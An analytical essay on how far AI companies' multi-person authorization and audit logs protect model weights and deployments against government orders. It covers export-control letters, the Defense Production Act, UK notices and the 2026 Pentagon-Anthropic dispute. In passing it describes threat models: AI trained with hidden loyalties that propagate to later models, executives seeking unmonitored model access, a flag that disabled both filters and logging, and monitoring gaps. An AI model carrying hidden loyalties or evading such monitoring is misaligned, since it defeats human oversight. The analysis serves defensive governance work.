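# What an AI company's internal controls are still worth when a government can order everyone to comply

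## How the controls work, and why one order can defeat them

Companies that build the most capable AI models limit what any one employee can do with them, in large part through two internal controls. To prevent misuse, multi-person authorization requires a set number of designated people to approve a sensitive action before it goes ahead. Banks have long opened vaults this way, and armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. The people whose approval or credential the rule requires are called keyholders. An audit log records who requested, approved and carried out each sensitive action, and when, so that someone can discover misuse afterwards.

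Both controls depend on people who can refuse. An authorization rule adds protection only if the keyholders can refuse independently of one another, and a government order addressed to all of them at once can remove that independence. A control's residual value is whatever it still achieves against an actor it cannot stop.

### One request, step by step

The clearest public example concerns model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, protects its weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited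 period. These steps make an attacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. The company also collects security events in a central log, where software analyzes them and raises alerts.

A full log entry for such a request would record the employee, the stated reason, the approver, the time of each step and when access ended. It would also record what the employee did with the weights, because an approval alone doesn't show whether the use matched the stated reason.

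Bigger decisions, such as releasing a model or loosening the oversight of AI agents, go to more senior people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and "responsible scaling officers" (executives in charge of a company's safety policy) still make these decisions. Sometimes one person's approval has been enough. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of safety targets the company has completed or changed, includes a rule that let its Responsible Scaling Officer allow temporary internal use of a new model before an alignment audit was complete. The audit and another approval had to follow within a reasonable period. The company retired that goal in October 2026.

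Such rules also typically cover running a model without its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A single software flag, intended only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run a model over all of them. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. Staff read the 62 that neither the company's own teams nor deliberate testing explained, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a lucky outcome for a poor design, in which switching off the filters also switched off the logging that should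 have been a second line of defense.

Even a complete log is useful only if it gets reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and staff review about 50. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. As of late 2026, this is still a goal.

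### Whom the controls guard against

The controls ordinarily target thieves and careless or dishonest employees. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes nation-state attackers, state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not promise protection against the people who use the two-person rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models the controls of a typical frontier AI company, including multi-party access for the most sensitive assets. It notes that Anthropic's 2026 risk reports still exclude sophisticated insiders and nation-states.

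Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI for a more ambitious purpose, seizing control of a state. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs and were built to obey one leader would remove that need. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a head of state who dismantles the checks on his own office normally has to give supporters a justification they can rally behind, whereas AI replacements would carry out instructions with far less resistance.

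Forethought names heads of state, company leaders and military officials as most likely to attempt this, because each could obtain powerful AI that nobody else has. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access by citing productivity or the need to reduce legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would struggle to stop either. The executive is also well placed to train a hidden loyalty into a model, which can then pass it on to the models it helps to build. The head of state already commands the army and the civil service, and can push for the AI systems used there to put presidential orders first.

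Forethought's remedies include logged interfaces or multi-party permissions for any model without guardrails, several reviewers for all code used in developing a model, and security that holds against the most senior executives. Requiring several keyholders to approve the use of a model makes other people's cooperation necessary again, but only at that point.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but still expects them to help, partly because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if nothing already stood in their way. The argument is fair for a chief executive, who would have to dismantle the rule in front of the staff. It is weaker for a government, which can leave the rule in place and order the keyholders to approve.

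### The arithmetic of an order

Take a rule that requires three of five keyholders, and suppose that each would independently agree to an improper request with probability 0.2. The request passes if three, four or all five agree:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The request passes about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if one person decided alone. If a binding order raises each keyholder's probability of agreeing to 95%, the same formula shows that the request passes about 99.9% of the time.

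These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but the conclusion holds even if they change quite a lot. If the order raises each keyholder's chance of approving only to 0.8, the request still passes 94% of the time. Compared with a single keyholder, a majority vote makes approval less likely when each member's chance of approving is below one half and more likely when it is above, so under the order in this example, the five keyholders are more likely to comply as a group than any one of them would be alone.

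The table compares four rules to show whether more keyholders would help. Its last column assumes that one in ten improper requests is backed by a binding order.

| Approvals required | Passes with no order | Passes under an order | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.9% | 15.2% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | over 99.9% | 11.8% |
| 8 of 15 | 0.4% | over 99.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 77.4% | 7.8% |

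Going from five keyholders to fifteen almost eliminates the ordinary risk but does not reduce the risk from the order. The overall risk cannot fall below 10%, however large the majority panel grows, because that is how often the order comes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, backup pumps protect a plant when one pump breaks, but not when they all run off the same power line and it fails.

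Requiring all five to agree works better, since one refusal is then enough to block the order. But one absent or stubborn keyholder also blocks every legitimate request. The chance that all five comply is also probably higher than 77%. That figure is right only if each person's remaining 5% chance of refusing is independent, and all five are likely to hear the same advice from the company's lawyers.

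Keyholders who live under another country's law weaken the effect of a single government order, but only if the threshold cannot be met without them. If two of the five live abroad and their probability of approving stays at 0.2, a three-of-five rule still passes the request 91% of the time, because the three at home are enough. With a threshold of four, the figure drops to 31%. Both figures assume that the company does not change the rule. If an order binds the company itself, the company can comply by editing the software that counts approvals, provided it is able to edit it.

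Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies may soon hand some go/no-go decisions to AI agents. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to those agents, because five approvals from five copies of one model running under the same instructions amount to little more than one approval.

### Orders to stop

The orders discussed so far require the company to do something. A rule that many people must approve an action offers no protection against an order to stop one, because withholding approval gives the government what it wants. Under a three-of-five rule, the government can keep a new model off the market if only three keyholders withhold consent. To take down a model already in use, it may need only the engineer who can switch it off.

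The US government used this kind of power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The coverage gathered in OECD's *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) attributes the order to fears about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The order would have had the same effect however many people held keys to the model weights.

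A developer could require several approvals for a shutdown too, but the added protection wouldn't justify the delay. A company needs to be able to halt a misbehaving model quickly, and the keyholders would comply with a binding order anyway. Because a shutdown needs fewer approvals, officials can also use it as leverage, threatening to stop something the company wants to run unless it approves something the keyholders would otherwise refuse.

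### Five adversaries

How much the controls are worth depends on who is asking, and on what authority.

A rogue insider has no power over the keyholders, so their decisions stay roughly independent and the 5.8% figure applies. A chief executive who can dismiss keyholders is also an insider, but a much more dangerous one, because the threat of dismissal affects all of them at once.

Informal pressure is a request, threat or ultimatum from an official that invokes no binding legal power. The keyholders can legally refuse, but they may all be afraid of the same thing. If the pressure raises each keyholder's probability of agreeing to 0.5, the request will pass a three-of-five rule half the time.

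A contestable order cites a real legal power whose scope is open to dispute. For example, the US government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, for a purpose the law does not clearly cover. A court may grant a stay, which suspends the order while the court hears the challenge, so a delay between the demand and the action could give the court time to intervene.

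A government with a valid order is entitled to compliance. Some of these orders will be wise, and a control that could block them would put a handful of employees above the law. The controls can properly hold the company to exactly what the order requires and preserve the evidence of what it did.

A government that ignores the law may not need approvals, because it can seize the servers or threaten the keyholders in person. Once it does, the authorization rule gives no further protection, and a log helps only if a copy is already stored somewhere the government cannot reach.

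The same officials can move from one of these positions to another within a week, and a keyholder may not know which one a given letter represents. Even when the controls cannot block the state, they can help keyholders find out. They can make officials put a demand into formal legal process, because keyholders who will act only on a written order give officials a reason to produce one. They can also delay compliance, because collecting several approvals takes longer than collecting one, and a court may step in meanwhile. And they can leave a record for courts and legislators to use later, preferably in a tamper-evident log, where any changes or deletions show.

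## What a government can order, and which controls each order reaches

When a demand arrives, the company first has to work out what officials want. One letter can contain several demands, each of which may rest on a different legal power and need different employees to carry it out. Officials might tell a developer to stop offering a model, to serve the government ahead of other customers, to supply the model without its usual contractual limits, to retrain it without safeguards, or to hand over weights or records. The company has good legal arguments against some demands and almost none against others. It also matters whether anyone can undo the result if a court later sides with the company.

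### Stop offering a model

Export control is the US government's quickest way to take a model off the market. Exporters normally check the Commerce Department's published lists of controlled goods, software and technology to see whether a transaction needs a license. The department can bypass the lists by sending one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on certain transactions. Once the company has the letter, going ahead without a license is an offense, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

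*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter that led to the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

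Commerce cited two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), that lets the department require a license when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. The letter also covered foreigners everywhere, although the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued,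 arguing among other things that the department exceeded its authority.

The letter needs no prior hearing because Congress set up export control that way. The 2018 law gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. It also exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice, take comments and defend their reasoning in court. The letter also adds a license requirement only to future transactions, so it doesn't formally punish anyone for past conduct. Afterwards, the company can apply for a license, negotiate, or sue on the narrower grounds that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

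The letter binds the whole company, so it can disrupt multi-person authorization in a way that designers may not expect. If the license requirement covers foreign employees, foreign keyholders may lose access to the model they help guard. If two of five keyholders lose access and approval requires four, the company cannot approve anything until it changes the rule or gets a license. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks after the first letter, but only for Mythos 5.

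This demand is among the easiest to reverse. The weights stay where they were, so the company can restore the service when the order ends, although customers who needed the model during the order can't get that time back.

### Give the government priority access

For most of the other demands, the relevant law is the Defense Production Act (DPA). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed what the act allows in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, written in February 2026 after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against the company. Title I contains the power to compel companies, which Rozenshtein divides into two parts with very different legal footing.

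The president can issue a priority order, which requires a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts. Lawyers call these rated orders because they carry a priority rating. An AI developer would have to handle government requests first, but would provide the same service everyone else uses. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein treats it as well established.

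A priority order affects almost none of a developer's controls. It binds the people who allocate computing capacity, and they can comply without touching the weights or switching off a filter. Once the order ends, the queue goes back to normal. A company would gain little by fighting the order, but it should decide in advance not to take the extra capacity from its safety monitoring.

### Supply the model without contractual limits

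Under the less familiar part of Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration metals such as aluminum and copper. It has hardly used this power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. The statute is very broad, and courts have said little about its limits.

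Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the government demanded the same model without those terms, the outcome of the dispute would depend on whether it was asking for an existing product or a new one.

The government would argue that the product is the same, with the same weights and capabilities, and that only the terms of sale differ, which the allocation power lets the president set. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody. If that makes the unrestricted version a new product, the government has a harder case. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed that they can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine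 supports Baker's argument, since it makes judges skeptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous wording.

Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favors the government in this dispute, but doesn't make it an easy win. The company's argument also depends on its own record. A developer can plausibly say that its restrictions define the product if it has never waived them, but not if it has quietly waived them for a favored customer, because it has then already sold the product it claims not to make.

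Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Both grounds fit a developer whose usage policy applies to every customer. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise in either case, so a determined government can overrule a rejection, although a second department would have to take responsibility for doing so.

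This demand may never reach the keyholders. A two-person rule on access to weights does not apply when the change is a new contract clause and perhaps a different setting on one customer's account. The change needs only an executive to sign the clause and an engineer to change the setting. A developer that wants more people involved has to extend multi-person authorization to exemptions from its usage policy. If the developer later wins in court, it can restore the old terms but cannot undo what officials did with the model in the meantime.

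### Retrain the model without safeguards

Developers also build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse some requests. An order to train those refusals out looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would readily accept this argument. He compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, when one magistrate judge found that Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The comparison only partly favors the company, because the FBI relied on a procedural statute that fills gaps in other laws, whereas the DPA expressly allows compulsion.

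A developer could also challenge an order under the First Amendment. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, an order to retrain it may compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled whether it covers AI training.

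The company's existing models could make it much harder to argue that officials want a new product. Developers often keep versions that refuse very little, to test how dangerous a model's capabilities are. If the company has one, officials can ask for it instead of ordering new training. The company would then have to rely on another ground in 700.13(c), which covers items a supplier makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that keeps such models should therefore be careful about supplying them to outside customers, even once.

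Retraining needs more cooperation than any other demand. Researchers must prepare data, others must review code and approve computing time, and someone must test the result. An order can require the company to do all this, but it cannot make the work quick, and every step adds entries to the log. The company can also undo the retraining as long as it keeps the original weights and has not delivered the new ones.

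### Hand over weights or records

Title II of the DPA, which allowed the government to requisition property, would have suited a demand for weights, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A developer that has never supplied its weights to a customer therefore has strong arguments against giving them up under the act. The government could still try to allocate the weights as "materials" or order them as a product. The product argument would be much stronger against a company that already installs its models on customers' own machines.

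Two employees may be enough to transfer a model's weights to the government. Once officials have a copy, the company can't rely on a court ruling to get it back, and the officials could retrain the model themselves. A company should therefore treat a demand for weights as the most serious one it can receive, even if the demand has a weak basis.

Governments have well-settled ways of getting a company's records. Prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants, which a company may ask a court to narrow but can rarely defeat outright. Title VII of the DPA also lets the government gather information. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training, safety testing and model weights, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. As Rozenshtein points out, that precedent makes it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, though requiring a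 company to report on its weights is a much smaller demand than requiring it to hand them over.

A demand for records usually binds the legal department and whoever administers the data, and it can cover the audit log. Officials would then learn which keyholders approved or refused an earlier request. The company cannot undo that disclosure, but it keeps its own copy of the records and its controls still work.

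### Compliance under protest

The regulations allow a company to reject a rated order on certain grounds. It normally has 15 working days to accept or reject an order, or 10 if the order has the highest rating, but emergency orders can require an answer within hours. If Commerce overrules the rejection, the company must obey or risk prosecution.

At that point, Rozenshtein expects the company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency ruling that would pause the government's order. He takes this view from the legal researcher Charlie Bullock. Courts can sometimes grant such a ruling within days.

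The penalties make this the likely path. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term could deter a keyholder. The penalty applies to "any person", so an employee who personally blocks a binding order might be prosecuted. Obeying is much safer because the act shields companies from liability for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company should still protest in writing before it complies. Otherwise the government can argue that the company agreed to new terms, which would leave a court with little to decide.

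Obeying first and suing afterwards makes sense for an order to give the government priority access, and usually for an order to stop offering a model. If the order is to hand over model weights, the company needs a ruling before the transfer, because winning later would not undo it. This also strengthens the company's case for emergency relief, since courts consider whether the harm would be irreparable. However, judges often defer to the executive on national security, so the company cannot count on winning in time.

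### How long the act lasts

When Hegseth made his threat, most of the DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill has since moved that date to December 11, 2026, and changed nothing else in the act (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. At the end of November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had yet to pass a further funding measure and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. That stopgap would need its own provision to extend the DPA past December 11.

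A lapse in the Defense Production Act would give developers only limited protection. When the act lapsed in October and November 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones until Congress renewed it. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under open-ended contracts that already carried a rating, so a developer that sells to the government should check whether its current contracts have one. The liability shield would survive a lapse. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the section containing it among the few that never expire.

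Congress has also considered narrowing Title I. The president can now use it whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. An order for one company's service might avoid that test.

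The bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and would extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. Representative Warren Davidson proposed attaching the House bill to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The new limit would constrain the president only somewhat, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

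### The British alternative

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. That can include removing encryption the company itself applied. The definition of a communications company is broad and may cover a chatbot provider, though no public ruling has settled this. Such a notice suits a demand for users' conversations much better than a demand for weights or retraining.

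The British procedure has more checks at the start and far less publicity than an is-informed letter. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve the notice before it takes effect. The company can ask for a review and need not comply while the review is under way. But since Parliament amended the law in 2024, the company may not change its systems during the review in ways that would reduce existing access. It generally cannot reveal that the notice exists, so it would have to make any protest in private.

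Britain still uses this power. In early 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports of a notice demanding access to encrypted data. In August US officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but by October there were reports of a new notice limited to British users. Keyholders in London may therefore make an American order less effective but expose a developer with British customers to a secret British order.

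The table sets out the US demands. It assumes that officials stay within the law.

| Demand | Legal power | Time to comply | Controls left working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop offering a model | Is-informed letter; its use for AI access is new and disputed | Immediate | Audit log and protection of the weights; approval rules cannot keep the model running |
| Give priority access | DPA priority order; well settled | Usually 10–15 working days to accept or reject, then the delivery date in the order | Nearly all |
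| Supply without contractual limits | DPA compelled contract or allocation; disputed | The same for a rated order; an allocation order sets its own date | Protection of the weights; monitoring only if the new terms allow it |
| Retrain without safeguards | The same powers, with a weaker case | The same, plus the time that training and testing take | Approvals and logs for each step, which can slow the work but not lawfully block it |
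| Hand over weights | No clear DPA power since 1953 | The date in the order; the transfer itself can be quick | A log of the transfer; none over the government's copy |
| Hand over records | Subpoena, search warrant or DPA Title VII; largely settled | The date in the demand, unless a court changes it | Legal review of the scope, a log of what was disclosed, and all controls on the model |

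## Turning an informal demand into a formal order

Officials often ask informally before they use a legal power. They phone someone they know, call a meeting or set a deadline, because this is easy and often works. A company that acts on such a request has no order to challenge in court, and the Defense Production Act's liability shield doesn't protect it. The company can protect itself by not acting until it has the demand in writing. This rule works only if no employee can quietly break it, so it needs multi-person authorization.

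### The intake procedure

Every request from an official should go to one intake point, usually a team of lawyers with someone always on call. An engineer who gets a phone call from an agency then only has to ask the caller to send the request there in writing, and afterwards note who called, when, and what they wanted. Nobody should act on an oral request, not even the chief executive, who is the person a cabinet secretary will call.

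The written demand must name the legal power, the official using it, the exact action required and the deadline. If officials reply that they are only asking, the company knows it is free to decline.

An intake lawyer next checks that the document is genuine. The lawyer calls the agency on a number found independently, not the one on the letterhead, and confirms that the office sent the demand and that the signatory holds the power cited in it. Lawyers then review whether that power covers the action demanded, what is the least the company could do to comply, whether there is time to go to court first, and whether the company may tell anyone.

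The request goes to the keyholders only after that. The approval software can compute a hash of the demand, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and attach it to the request along with the exact action, the model concerned and an expiry date. The keyholders' approval covers only that action under that document, so if an official later wants a second model "under the same order", the company starts the process again. The software can't judge whether an order is lawful, but it can be set to ignore approvals for an official request that has no document attached.

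Without a rule requiring a formal written order, one sympathetic engineer with the right access can secretly do an agency a favor. The rule forces the engineer to persuade colleagues, who will ask to see the order. It also gives a nervous keyholder an impersonal reason to refuse. Suppose this lowers each keyholder's chance of giving in to pressure from 0.5 to 0.3. If three of five keyholders must approve a request, the chance of approval falls from 50% to about 16%. These figures are illustrative, but a small change in each keyholder's willingness to give in has a large effect on the group's decision. An employee could still disguise a favor as routine work, so whoever reviews the audit log should look for that too.

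Emergencies and classified orders both complicate the procedure. In a real emergency, such as an imminent attack, the company should take the same steps faster, calling the agency back within minutes and getting a written demand within a day or two. If the written demand doesn't arrive in time, the matter should go to the board automatically. Classified orders are harder because a keyholder without a security clearance can't read the document and would be approving only its fingerprint. A developer that works with intelligence agencies therefore needs enough cleared keyholders to meet the threshold, and a cleared outside lawyer to advise them.

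### Checking that an order is real

The best-known two-person rule checks that an order is authentic, not that the president is right to give it. In an American missile launch center, two officers receive a coded message, compare it with sealed codes from a safe that neither can open alone, and turn their keys together. Normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. These steps prevent a lone officer from launching and a crew from obeying a fake message. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Officers can refuse an unlawful order in principle, and General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. But the launch procedure does little to help a crew judge whether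 an order is lawful.

A keyholder can legally refuse an informal demand, but one who receives a valid order is in much the same position as the missile crew. The intake procedure exists largely so that keyholders can find out which they have received.

Requiring a formal order also catches impostors. American law lets technology companies hand over user data without a court order when they believe someone's life is in danger, and criminals have exploited this by sending forged emergency requests, often from hacked police email accounts. Checking the sender's address does not expose a forgery sent from one of these accounts. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that forged requests had led Apple and Meta to give hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. That same week, Discord confirmed to the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had also answered a forged request.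 In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that the problem was continuing. It advised them to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the legal codes cited were ones the supposed sender would use.

The forgers wanted a few lines of account data, which are worth far less than the model weights someone might seek with a forged order. That risk alone would make it worth verifying orders, even at a company that intended to obey every genuine one.

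### Why some demands never arrive in writing

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Rozenshtein used "proceduralism" to mean technology companies' habit of rejecting voluntary cooperation, insisting on the proper legal process and then handing over only what that process requires. He paired it with litigiousness, since a company that insists on process is more credible if it sometimes goes to court.

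Insisting on a formal order can stop a demand even if no one persuades the official that it is wrong. An official who has to put a request in writing must find a legal power for it, which usually means asking an agency lawyer. Someone senior must then sign, and their name will be on the document if a judge or congressional committee ever reads it. Some officials will decide that the request wouldn't hold up or isn't worth the trouble, and drop it. But the requirement also discourages reasonable requests from busy officials, and it won't stop determined officials with a plausible statute. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a formal order from the start, so there was no informal demand to convert.

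Dropped demands leave few traces, which makes the filter hard to study. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2009 draft report by the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which the *Guardian* published in 2013. It describes how the NSA asked phone and internet companies for help after the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the president's authority and without court orders. One company's general counsel did not refuse, but wanted an opinion from outside lawyers. The NSA decided that the risk of telling more people outweighed what the company could provide, and dropped the request.

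Another provider had been handing over phone records for years. After the *New York Times* exposed part of the program in December 2005, the provider became uneasy about continuing without being compelled. The Justice Department already considered the collection lawful, but the provider preferred a court order. According to the inspector general's draft, this drove the NSA to take the phone records program to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government surveillance applications in secret. The program had run for more than four years without a judge's supervision when the court approved it in May 2006.

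### Qwest

Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, is the usual example of a firm that refused. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, and that Qwest had declined to take part. Qwest's lawyers had reportedly asked the agency to take its proposal to the surveillance court. One of the newspaper's sources recalled the NSA saying that it didn't want to, because the court might not agree. The agency also turned down a suggested letter from the attorney general's office, for similar reasons. If the account is right, officials avoided seeking formal approval because they doubted they would get it, and Qwest's customers stayed out of the database because the company insisted on it.

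The day after the story appeared, a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed its outline. He said that the government had approached Qwest in the fall of 2001, and that Nacchio refused after learning that officials had no warrant and were reluctant to seek any legal process.

Nacchio had reasons to tell the story that way. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading, and in April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of selling Qwest shares while knowing that the company's prospects were worsening. As part of his defense, he said he had expected lucrative secret contracts, which he claimed the government withheld after he turned down an NSA request in February 2001. That request came months before the September 11 attacks, so it can't have been the one his lawyer described. The claim of retaliation has never been proved.

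BellSouth and Verizon denied *USA Today*'s description of their role, and at the end of June 2006 the newspaper told readers that it could not confirm that either had contracted to supply bulk calling records. The inspector general's draft, which identifies companies only by letters, describes one whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to help with call records for the Salt Lake City Olympics, but whose general counsel eventually decided against it. This may have been Qwest, whose territory included Salt Lake City. If so, the refusal was slower and less principled than in the popular account, and it owed more to the general counsel than to the chief executive who later took credit.

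Even on that reading, asking for legal authority kept one company out of the program, but it didn't stop the program, because the NSA had other suppliers. The draft also suggests that a company's resistance may come from its procedures more than from its chief executive, who can be flattered, frightened or offered a contract in a single meeting. A procedure that sends the question to the legal department gives the company a second chance to say no.

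### Phone records on request

The FBI's "exigent letters" show how an agency can misuse informal demands when nobody insists on a formal order. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that the bureau had sent three phone companies at least 739 of these letters between March 2003 and December 2005, asking for records on about 3,000 phone numbers. In a typical letter, the FBI cited urgent circumstances and claimed that it had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors, but usually it had not. Many of the requests involved no emergency, and the people who signed them had no authority to issue national security letters, the administrative demands that the FBI should have used.

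A second report, in 2010, explained how this became routine. The three companies had stationed employees inside the FBI's Communications Analysis Unit, where they worked alongside the agents who wanted the records. Agents asked for data by email, by phone, in person and on sticky notes. Company staff gave them "sneak peeks", checking whether a number had interesting records before anyone produced legal process. Some even drafted the exigent letters for FBI staff to sign. In one leak investigation, the unit obtained the phone records of *Washington Post* and *New York Times* reporters this way. The FBI stopped using the letters in 2007 and tried to cover earlier requests retroactively with blanket demands, which the inspector general also found improper.

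An intake lawyer would have rejected a standard exigent letter because it promised a subpoena instead of including one. Checking who had signed the letter would have given the lawyer a second reason to reject it. The companies surely had competent lawyers, but those lawyers had no real chance to review the requests, because the requester could ask someone at the next desk to run the search.

A second approver would have helped only if that person worked somewhere else. Two employees who share an office with the agents, and perhaps socialize with them, will probably find the same requests reasonable. This is the common-cause failure from the arithmetic of orders, but here friendship causes it instead of law. An AI developer that stations engineers at a government agency should therefore ensure they cannot meet the approval threshold without keyholders at headquarters.

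### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic faced both informal and formal pressure within a single week. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move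 to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Neither was yet an order. Hegseth made both threats orally, and the court knows what he said because Anthropic's head of policy attended the meeting and later described it in a declaration that the government did not dispute.

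Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

Several agencies acted on the president's post within hours. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "[p]er POTUS". None of these agencies seems to have asked which law the post relied on. Lin later held that eight of them had issued orders without legal authority.

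Michael then wrote a four-page justification for the Pentagon dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed a formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

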